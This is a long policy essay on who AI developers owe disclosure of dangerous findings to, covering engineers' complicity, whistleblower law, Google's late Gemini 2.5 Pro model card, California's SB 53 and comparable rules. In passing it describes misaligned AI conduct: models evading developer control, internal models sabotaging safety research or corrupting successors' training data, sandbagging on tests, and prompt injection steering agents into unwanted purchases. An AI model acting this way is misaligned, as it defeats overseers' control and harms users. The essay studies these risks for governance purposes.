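The remaining argument is that the engineer is herself owed disclosure, because she is helping to make something that could kill people and can't decide whether to go on without knowing the risks. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group is doing are accountable for the harm it does, even if their own part made no difference. One of his cases is the bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew had much effect on the firestorm. On Kutz's account, an engineer who improved the water model's coding skills would be accountable for the resulting harm even if a colleague would have done the same work a month later.

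In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, and hold that the contributor must have known, or should have known, what she was contributing to. Her blame then depends on how bad the wrong was and how much her contribution mattered, among other things.

An AI company that keeps its engineers in the dark about risks gives them grounds for complaint, even if their ignorance excuses them from blame. Suppose a driver delivers a locked van that turns out to have a bomb in it. Nobody blames him, but he has a complaint against whoever loaded the van, separate from the victims' complaint, because they used him to do something he would have refused to do. The engineer's complaint would be of the same kind. Her excuse is weaker than the driver's, though, because AI companies say publicly that their models may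 be dangerous, so under a "should have known" standard she can't easily claim that the idea never occurred to her. She may therefore share the blame even though she didn't know enough to decide whether to take part.

The company may reply that the release is justified, so she is not complicit in any wrong. That could be true, but without the finding she has to take the company's word for it.

The two accounts differ over which staff have a claim. Kutz's test could give one to a recruiter who knowingly joined the company's effort to build the model. Lepora and Goodin's test gives a stronger claim to the people who trained the model than to canteen staff. Neither test depends on an employment contract, so a contractor who wrote tasks for the training data has as good a claim as a salaried colleague doing the same work.

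### The Manhattan Project and Joseph Rotblat

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, took the opposite approach. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. The project employed some 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, separated uranium for the bomb by sitting at control panels and keeping needles within a set range. Most of them learned what the work was for when the news of Hiroshima came.

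If the participation argument is sound, Groves did these women some wrong by withholding information from them, even though he had about as good a reason for secrecy as anyone ever has. They knew it was war work, and many would surely have stayed if he had told them the rest, but some might have left. I can't say how many, and neither could Groves, because nobody asked them.

The secrecy also created hazards. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. He had to travel to Tennessee to explain it. He also recalled that army technicians doing calculations at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing the purpose of the work, then nine in three months once they learned it. Feynman told these stories decades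 later and may have polished them.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, was among the few who knew about the bomb. He had joined because he feared Germany would build one first. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that he asked to go home after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their attempt. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

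Rotblat had known about the weapon all along, but a fact about Germany changed his mind. So a participant may need to know the facts on which the case for continuing depends, as well as the hazard itself. An AI engineer who stays because she thinks a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model would want to know if her managers had stopped believing that.

Rotblat was allowed to leave only if he kept his reasons from his colleagues, so he told them he was worried about his wife, whom the war had cut off in Poland. His departure therefore warned nobody. Most of the scientists who knew what they were building stayed on after Germany surrendered, which suggests that telling people does not make many of them leave. It does let them object, which the women at the control panels could not do because they did not know what they were making. In July 1945 seventy scientists at the project's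 Chicago laboratory signed the physicist Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb without first giving Japan the chance to surrender on stated terms.

### Secrecy, pay and consent

A developer with thousands of employees can't expect what it tells all of them to stay inside the company. As with a public notice, that justifies withholding the attack method and, for a time, the name of the software. It is a much weaker reason to tell staff nothing. An attacker learns little from a notice that the model, with its safeguards off, carried out an attack on infrastructure that could kill thousands, and developers already publish findings of roughly this kind in system cards. A government at war with Germany also had more to protect than a company does, because some of a company's secrets are only product plans.

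Staff don't give up their claim to know by earning high salaries and signing confidentiality agreements, though some argue that they do. Extra pay for dangerous work compensates a worker, such as a diver, for risks to herself. It doesn't compensate the residents or reduce her part in the harm. She can also promise to keep quiet about what she learns without agreeing not to learn it.

An employee could still waive her claim to be told about dangerous findings if she knew what she was waiving. People who join a weapons laboratory do something close to that, because they know what kind of place it is. A developer that wanted such a waiver would have to ask whether she was willing to work on a model that might enable mass killing without being told when the company found that it could. Her consent would also lose force as models became more capable, so agreeing when they could barely write code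 would count for little once one could attack a water plant. If she hasn't agreed to anything like this, then under the participation argument she is entitled to a brief notice of the finding before the release.

### What whistleblower law protects

Telling employees about a risk would do little for anyone else if the company could fire them for passing the information on. No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies, although railway, food, aviation and nuclear workers have their own laws. Wilson and colleagues describe how OpenAI employees relied on securities law in a July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The employees argued in part that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this argument, staff at a company that had made no commitments would have nothing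 to report.

California's general whistleblower statute protects people who report violations of law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model after tests show that, with a little effort to get past its refusals, it can help someone make a biological weapon. A tester who warned the government would have no protection under that statute unless the company had broken a law. Illinois and New York, by contrast, protect reports of serious dangers to public health or safety. Federal trade-secret immunity is narrower, covering only confidential disclosures to officials or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law.

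California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, partly closes the gap, and it also requires companies to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report violations of it, but protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), a catastrophic risk must be one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem.

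In the water case, the testers would probably count as covered employees. An engineer who heard about the result over lunch probably wouldn't, even though she helped build the model. A contractor who set up the replica plant would have no protection, because the legislature took contractors out of the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. These limits make some sense if the purpose is to hear from people who understand the risk, but not if staff have a claim because they take part in the work.

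Lawyers also disagree about what covered employees could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees could sue for damages for any harm they suffered. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds no compensatory or punitive damages in the law and expects long litigation over the remedies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* does meet part of the letter's second request by requiring large developers to give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously, though only to the company itself.

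The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. According to the sponsors' summary, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), it would protect current and former employees who disclose violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers. It would therefore cover lawful but dangerous conduct, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Under the bill, the engineer who heard about the finding over lunch could report it to the government.

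It is less clear whether the bill covers contractors. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reads it as covering independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and Coons proposed to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Both were still proposals in August. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Senate leaders its minimum demands for a federal AI law. It did not include whistleblower protection among them, but listed it with other measures that deserved attention.

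An engineer who learns of a danger may also want to stop working on the model without losing her job. Aviation workers can refuse work that they reasonably believe violates air safety rules. A similar rule for AI would not help her in the water case, because the release would probably not break any rules. Enforcement can also be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate the retaliation complaint of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing.

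### Letters, resignations and dismissals in 2026

AI staff are far more willing to speak publicly than they were in 2024. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. But the statement criticised no particular company and disclosed no findings, and signing it carried little risk because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed it too.

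Other employees gave public warnings when they resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, called in The Atlantic for AI companies to be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Xinhua's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) adds that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, and that he thought the company hurried from one launch to the next without enough care. Both men warned about how companies behave in general, and the news reports do not describe either of them revealing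 a specific danger that his employer had hidden.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees around the end of September is harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in. The third was Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. OpenAI says all three violated its rules on sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

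The three give a different account. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to The Information, and say the article undermined their own work on limits to such models. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The letter also warns that colleagues who don't know what is allowed will stop raising concerns. That could happen even if the company had good grounds for all three dismissals.

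If Korbak's account is right, California's protection for people who report lawful but catastrophic risks would probably not have covered what he told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

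## Users and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Users know much less about a model than the staff who build it, and most of what a developer tells them about its dangers is in the system card. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model yet, without one. The dispute that followed was about what Google had promised, and to whom. It also tests the argument from consent, that a company owes users a warning so that they can decide whether to accept a product's risks.

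### The release and the missing card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. TIME reports that within days the company had opened it to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results in a model card at the full launch. Doshi described experimental releases as limited and meant for collecting feedback. By 9 April Fortune (2025) had reported critics' view that Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, according to the campaign group PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

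Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card had a long table of benchmark scores against rival models and a much shorter table of safety results. The safety table gave only changes from an older Gemini model, such as a 3.6-point fall in the rate at which text answers broke Google's safety policies, so readers couldn't tell how often the new model still broke them. Google listed the main safety limitations as over-refusal and tone, because the model sometimes turned down harmless requests and could sound preachy. The card mentioned tests for severe risks but gave no results, and it did not mention outside testers. A footnote in the later version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, confirms that this "preview" was the same model as the March "experimental" one.

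Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished testing or was holding back results until the model reached every user (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific tests, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It now mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

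### The Seoul commitments and Google's reply

On 29 August about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), called on Google DeepMind to treat any model the public can use as deployed, set a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model. The British government had already avoided giving a verdict in a 7 July answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), in which the minister Feryal Clark said only that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements.

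The parliamentarians were relying on voluntary commitments that Google and 15 other companies made on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text. In paragraph I the companies promise to assess risks before deploying a model, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph VII they promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They still promise to share what they can't publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

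Whether Google broke these promises depends on which paragraph is considered. The companies set no deadline for publishing results and did not specifically promise model cards. They defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, so Google had no clear obligation to give the British institute early access. PauseAI itself says Google violated only the spirit of paragraph I. Its complaint under paragraph VIII is stronger, because that paragraph contains no exception for commercial secrets and Google had not answered a direct question.

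Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Paragraph VIII calls for this sort of explanation, but Google gave it five months late and in answer to a journalist.

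Other companies also fell short. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, notes that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

The commitments were promises to governments and the public. They mention users in only one passage, which is about helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers which details should go to which recipients, a question that paragraph VII leaves open.

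### What system cards contain now

Developers' reports have grown much longer since then, and they concentrate on severe risks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* still found large differences between developers. It rated Anthropic's reporting on biological and chemical weapons as highly detailed and Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and it found no such reporting from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

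That November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered four areas of severe risk: weapons information, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation. It also included an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards, monitoring after launch, independent external testing, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 19 Gemini model cards dated between November 2025 and November 2026, though some dates may be those of updates.

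xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is organised around malicious use and loss of control, with tests of the model's abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers similar dangers along with users' wellbeing, and in it Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. Its next card, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lays out its contents, also has a report by METR on the model's capabilities and a section on agents.

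The obvious place for a developer in the water case to report its finding would therefore be under cybersecurity, but reporting it there would not necessarily satisfy anyone's claim to disclosure.

### Consent and the learned intermediary

The consent argument for disclosure draws on product law as well as medicine. A manufacturer has to warn buyers of dangers that it knows about, or could know about, when it sells the product, and the buyer can then refuse it or use it more carefully. In both cases the person warned is the one at risk, and she can avoid that risk by refusing.

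On this view, Google's excuse for the missing card, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, is a reason to tell users more. People who try an experimental treatment are entitled to more information than ordinary patients, because doctors know less about what it might do to them. If Gemini 2.5 Pro really was an experiment on hundreds of millions of people, they had a stronger claim to the test results.

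But the results would have been little use to most of them. Someone deciding whether to let Gemini draft her emails gains nothing from learning that it has become better at hacking. She would learn more about the product from even the thin note about over-refusal. Users' consent is therefore only a small part of why the delay mattered, and the parliamentarians were mostly complaining on behalf of the public.

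Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American courts usually hold that a drug maker meets its duty to warn by warning doctors rather than patients. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), the doctrine rests on three premises: doctors have the specialised knowledge to weigh a drug's risks and benefits, they deal with patients directly, and they are best placed to fit the warning to each patient. The doctor receives the warning on the patient's behalf, so a patient whose doctor forgets to mention a side effect has a complaint against the doctor.

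Courts have refused to apply the doctrine where no doctor really stood between the maker and the patient. In 1968 a federal appeals court sided with a man who caught polio after taking a vaccine at a mass clinic. No doctor had weighed the risk for him, so the maker had to make sure the warning reached the people taking it. In 1999 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women could not rely on their doctors alone to warn them. A consumer chatbot resembles both products, since companies advertise it to the public and anyone can use it without seeing a professional.

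A hospital that builds a triage assistant on a frontier model comes closest to the doctor's role. It has specialists, knows its patients, and can decide not to use the model. However, it learns about the model largely from the same model card as everyone else, so it would need more information from the developer to judge the risks for anyone. A safety institute may understand the risks better, but it has no relationship with individual users and can't withhold the product from them. In the Gemini case, the British institute got the model only after people were already using it.

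Most users have no independent person to explain a chatbot's risks to them, as a doctor explains a drug's risks to a patient, so the developer has to warn them itself. The chatbot could explain the risks in terms suited to each user, and it may have a good deal of information about her, but the developer would still be warning her through its own product.

### Where a warning helps the user

Direct warnings make most sense where the user bears the harm and can do something to avoid it, as with health advice. By 2026 about a third of American adults had used a chatbot for physical health information in the past year. A user who knows how often the model gets such answers wrong can check them with a doctor. A stock disclaimer is less useful to her. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room* warns manufacturers that labelling a tool "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" may not protect them,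 because plaintiffs will argue that the design invites that use.

Warning users is harder when they turn to a chatbot for companionship. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a lawsuit over the death of a ChatGPT user, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI failed to warn of psychological dependency when it released GPT-4o. They also allege that adequate warnings would have made the user more sceptical, prompted him to get help from people, and prevented his death. It is hard to know what a warning would have changed, because a user who already depends on a chatbot may be less able to weigh a warning about dependency. To support a real choice, the warning probably has to come at the start and be repeated later, as a doctor checks on a patient who takes an addictive painkiller.

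The consent argument for telling users about risks fits best when an agent spends its user's money. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that follows them may buy something the user never wanted. Anthropic's newest card has a section on these attacks. The user bears most of the loss, and a plain figure for how often the attacks succeed would help her decide whether to set a spending limit, approve each purchase, or keep the agent away from her bank account.

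### People who never accepted the terms

In the water case, suppose a user reads about the finding and closes her account. Her chance of drinking poisoned water stays the same, because the poisoner still has his account. She can refuse the product but not a catastrophe that someone else causes with it, so a warning about that danger doesn't give her the kind of choice that consent protects. She might still want to know so that she can stop paying the company, but her claim to be told would then rest on her part in making the hazard, and a monthly subscription contributes much less than an engineer's work.

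Users also can't accept the risk for other people. Similarly, a patient who takes antibiotics can consent only to her own side effects, though overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect people who never took the drug. Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, notes that chatbots have come under scrutiny for encouraging users to harm others as well as themselves. A victim of such an attack may never have used the chatbot or seen its terms of service, so the company can't say that she accepted the risk.

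Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter to Google, asked people to imagine a car maker inviting feedback from the public "when they crash or when they bump into pedestrians". Drivers could perhaps agree to such an experiment, but pedestrians would be put at risk without being asked.

### Whether a public card warns everyone

A developer could reply that it has warned users and non-users alike by publishing its system card. Courts sometimes count publication as notice even to people who never read it. For example, a land buyer is bound by claims in the public register whether or not she looked. That is fair because buyers know they should search the register and can do so easily. A resident drinking tap water has no comparable reason to look up an AI company's test results.

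There is little direct evidence on who reads system cards, but their length suggests that few lay people do. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a regular reviewer of these documents put Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages and admitted skipping parts of it. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined whether cards and related reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give an argument that an outsider could follow from a measured behaviour, through the safeguards, to the remaining risk. He concludes that where they don't, readers get a summary of the company's judgement that they can trace only partly to its evidence. Samadi is one analyst who read a handful of documents, but he is a specialist, and lay readers would presumably find the argument harder to follow.

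A lay reader who finished a system card would still struggle to act on it. She might learn that Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, but she could not check that estimate or lower her own share of the risk. European drug makers write a technical summary for doctors and a plain leaflet for patients. System cards resemble the technical summary, and a developer could easily add a leaflet. It would help users with the choices they face, such as whether to trust an agent with a bank account. It would help the resident much less, because she has nothing to refuse.

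Model cards can still serve the public through journalists and policy specialists, who were the first to object to the missing Gemini report. PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of parliament, who could put pressure on Google in a way a single user could not. This is a good reason to publish, but it rests on self-government, which requires disclosure before release, so even a card published on the day of release, 25 March, would have come too late.

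## California's public and confidential reports

Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card because its promises were voluntary and set no deadline for publication. California made such reports a legal duty five months after the card appeared, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The act requires frontier developers to tell the public some of what they know about catastrophic risk and to tell a state office some of the rest in confidence.

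### Which companies and dangers the act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, and none may make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large ones must tell the public what risks they found. A smaller company's release report must list details such as the model's languages and intended uses, but need not mention risks.

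The act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, applies to a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
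- evade the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that people could find elsewhere don't count, and neither do risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

The water finding may not fit this definition. If the poisoner gives the model a goal and leaves it to break into the plant, that is a cyberattack without human oversight, and the victims would easily exceed 50. If he works through the attack with the model step by step, the residents face the same danger, but a human is supervising the model. The finding would then count only if an overdose of chlorine in the mains is a chemical weapon, which a company's lawyers could dispute.

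### What the public gets

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. Within 30 days of a material change to the framework, the company must publish the new version and justify the change. The state sets no minimum standard, so a company with a weak plan can comply by describing the plan and following it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls the approach "very light-touch" because companies only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

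Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. A system card with this information is enough. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have missed this deadline. Google might have replied that the release was experimental, because the act exempts giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. That exemption fits access for a testing firm much better than access for hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

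Users can read a report published on the day of release before they sign up, but it comes too late for citizens who might want to object. The residents in the water case might also hear of the danger only in general terms.

Only the state attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, and the civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

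The state also has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that in the act's first year the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, when it released its Astra models. Whether or not the group is right, it could make the accusation only because OpenAI's commitments were public. Outsiders can't make the same check on reports that companies file in confidence.

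### What the state gets in confidence

The confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. Frontier developers of any size must tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office must include the date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office only has to review the companies' reports.

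Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The act doesn't require the office to review them or give it any power to act on them. The office may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the act doesn't give similar permission for the summaries. An official who read something alarming in a summary might therefore not be sure whom she could tell.

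Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report doesn't have to cover internal use, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

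In the water case, the developer would owe the office very little before the release. The test wasn't a critical safety incident, and the danger comes from what customers could do with the model, so that danger hardly belongs in a summary about internal use. The act also doesn't require the developer to notify the maker of the control software, or anyone else who could fix a flaw or be harmed by it.

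### How internal use left the public reports

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish risk assessments of models they used internally. The Assembly committee's analysis, for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the removal of this requirement among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The changes also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

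Not every change favoured the companies. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version that defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, twice the final threshold. That version also required companies to report incidents to the attorney general. Sending the reports to the emergency office instead may make companies more candid, since the office can't sue them, but it also has less power to act on the reports.

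At the end of the act, the Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that public disclosure of the reports "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is a good reason to withhold details, such as how a company monitors its models, but not to withhold everything. Companies could have redacted a public version on the same ground, as they can redact everything else they publish under the act.

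*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives a more developed case on both sides. It focuses on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's computer systems. If such a model were misaligned or compromised, it could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code, or corrupt the training data of its successors. Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a company must reveal about such use.

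Charnock and colleagues give several reasons for openness. Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company has missed, rivals may copy better practices, and people can later compare a company's published claims with what it did. As an example of outside scrutiny, they cite David Rein of the evaluator METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Rein was a specialist working directly on the systems, so his success is better evidence for giving experts access than for publishing reports.

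They also take the dangers of openness seriously. Describing a company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. If a company revealed that it was moving much more of its computing power to automated research, its rivals might speed up their own. And a company that has to publish unwelcome findings may look less hard for them.

Their answer is a short public report, with the sensitive details going to regulators and independent evaluators. Companies would update it every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They would give priority to four things:

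1. which worrying behaviours the company watches for in its models, and how it would respond to them;
2. how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
3. what safeguards apply to internal models;
4. what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The companies already write confidential summaries for California, so producing a public version should take little extra work. The risks also seem manageable, because several companies have voluntarily published this kind of information. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed a leap in hacking ability in its Mythos model before releasing it. The hardest item to decide on is how far internal models are ahead of public ones, because it is what citizens deciding how to regulate AI most need to know and also what competitors would most like to know. Charnock and colleagues leave it to later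 research to determine which facts should go to the public and which to regulators.

A company could understate the risks in these reports, and nobody without access to its internal models could tell. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, but they did so voluntarily.

### Redaction and trade secrets

Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act doesn't expressly give anyone outside the company a right to see that version.

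*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) argued that clauses like this could defeat the laws that contain them. It was written about draft bills in four states, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and its secrecy has commercial value. This could include a new way of testing a model, or even the fact that a company has achieved some capability. A company could therefore comply fully and still publish a framework that nobody could use to judge the risk. It could also make doubtful secrecy claims, because these are usually settled only if someone goes to court.

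Hattingh also worries that lenient rules now will make stricter ones harder to adopt later. American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Constitution restricts the government's power to take property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the federal government could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, though it could publish data submitted when no such promise was in force. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. No one had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from a long tradition of leaving them alone. AI companies could develop a similar expectation if states let them redact freely for some years.

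Hattingh proposes barring companies from claiming trade secrecy for anything the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the attorney general contest redactions. The proposal is reasonable, but it would not cover every case. In the water case, the developer would redact the software's name on grounds of public safety, which the ban on trade secrecy claims would not affect. Review by the attorney general would help more, because someone other than the company would decide whether public safety required the omission. Companies could also respond to a strict rule by writing vaguer frameworks, since they decide most of what goes into them.

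### How Europe, New York and Illinois divide the recipients

Other governments have split disclosure between the public and officials in much the same way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that companies write and publish, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws in the table. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act.

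| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a risk summary with each release, both open to redaction | The Office of Emergency Services gets internal-use summaries, usually quarterly, and incident reports within 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | The European Commission's AI Office gets the full framework, a model report that covers internal use, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
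| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework that covers internal use, and reports on new models | A state office gets confidential quarterly internal-use summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | A safety framework | State officials get reports of critical safety incidents, which the law defines as California does |

The European code differs most from the rest because its signatories give officials the full results of their tests, while the public may get only a summary. In California the public documents are the main ones, and the state receives no fuller version of a release report. So if a Californian company redacts a finding, neither the state nor the public sees it, whereas a European regulator would still have it. For the water finding, the European arrangement is probably better for the residents' safety, because someone with expertise and legal powers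 would read the details. California's is better for citizens who want to judge for themselves, provided the company doesn't redact too much.

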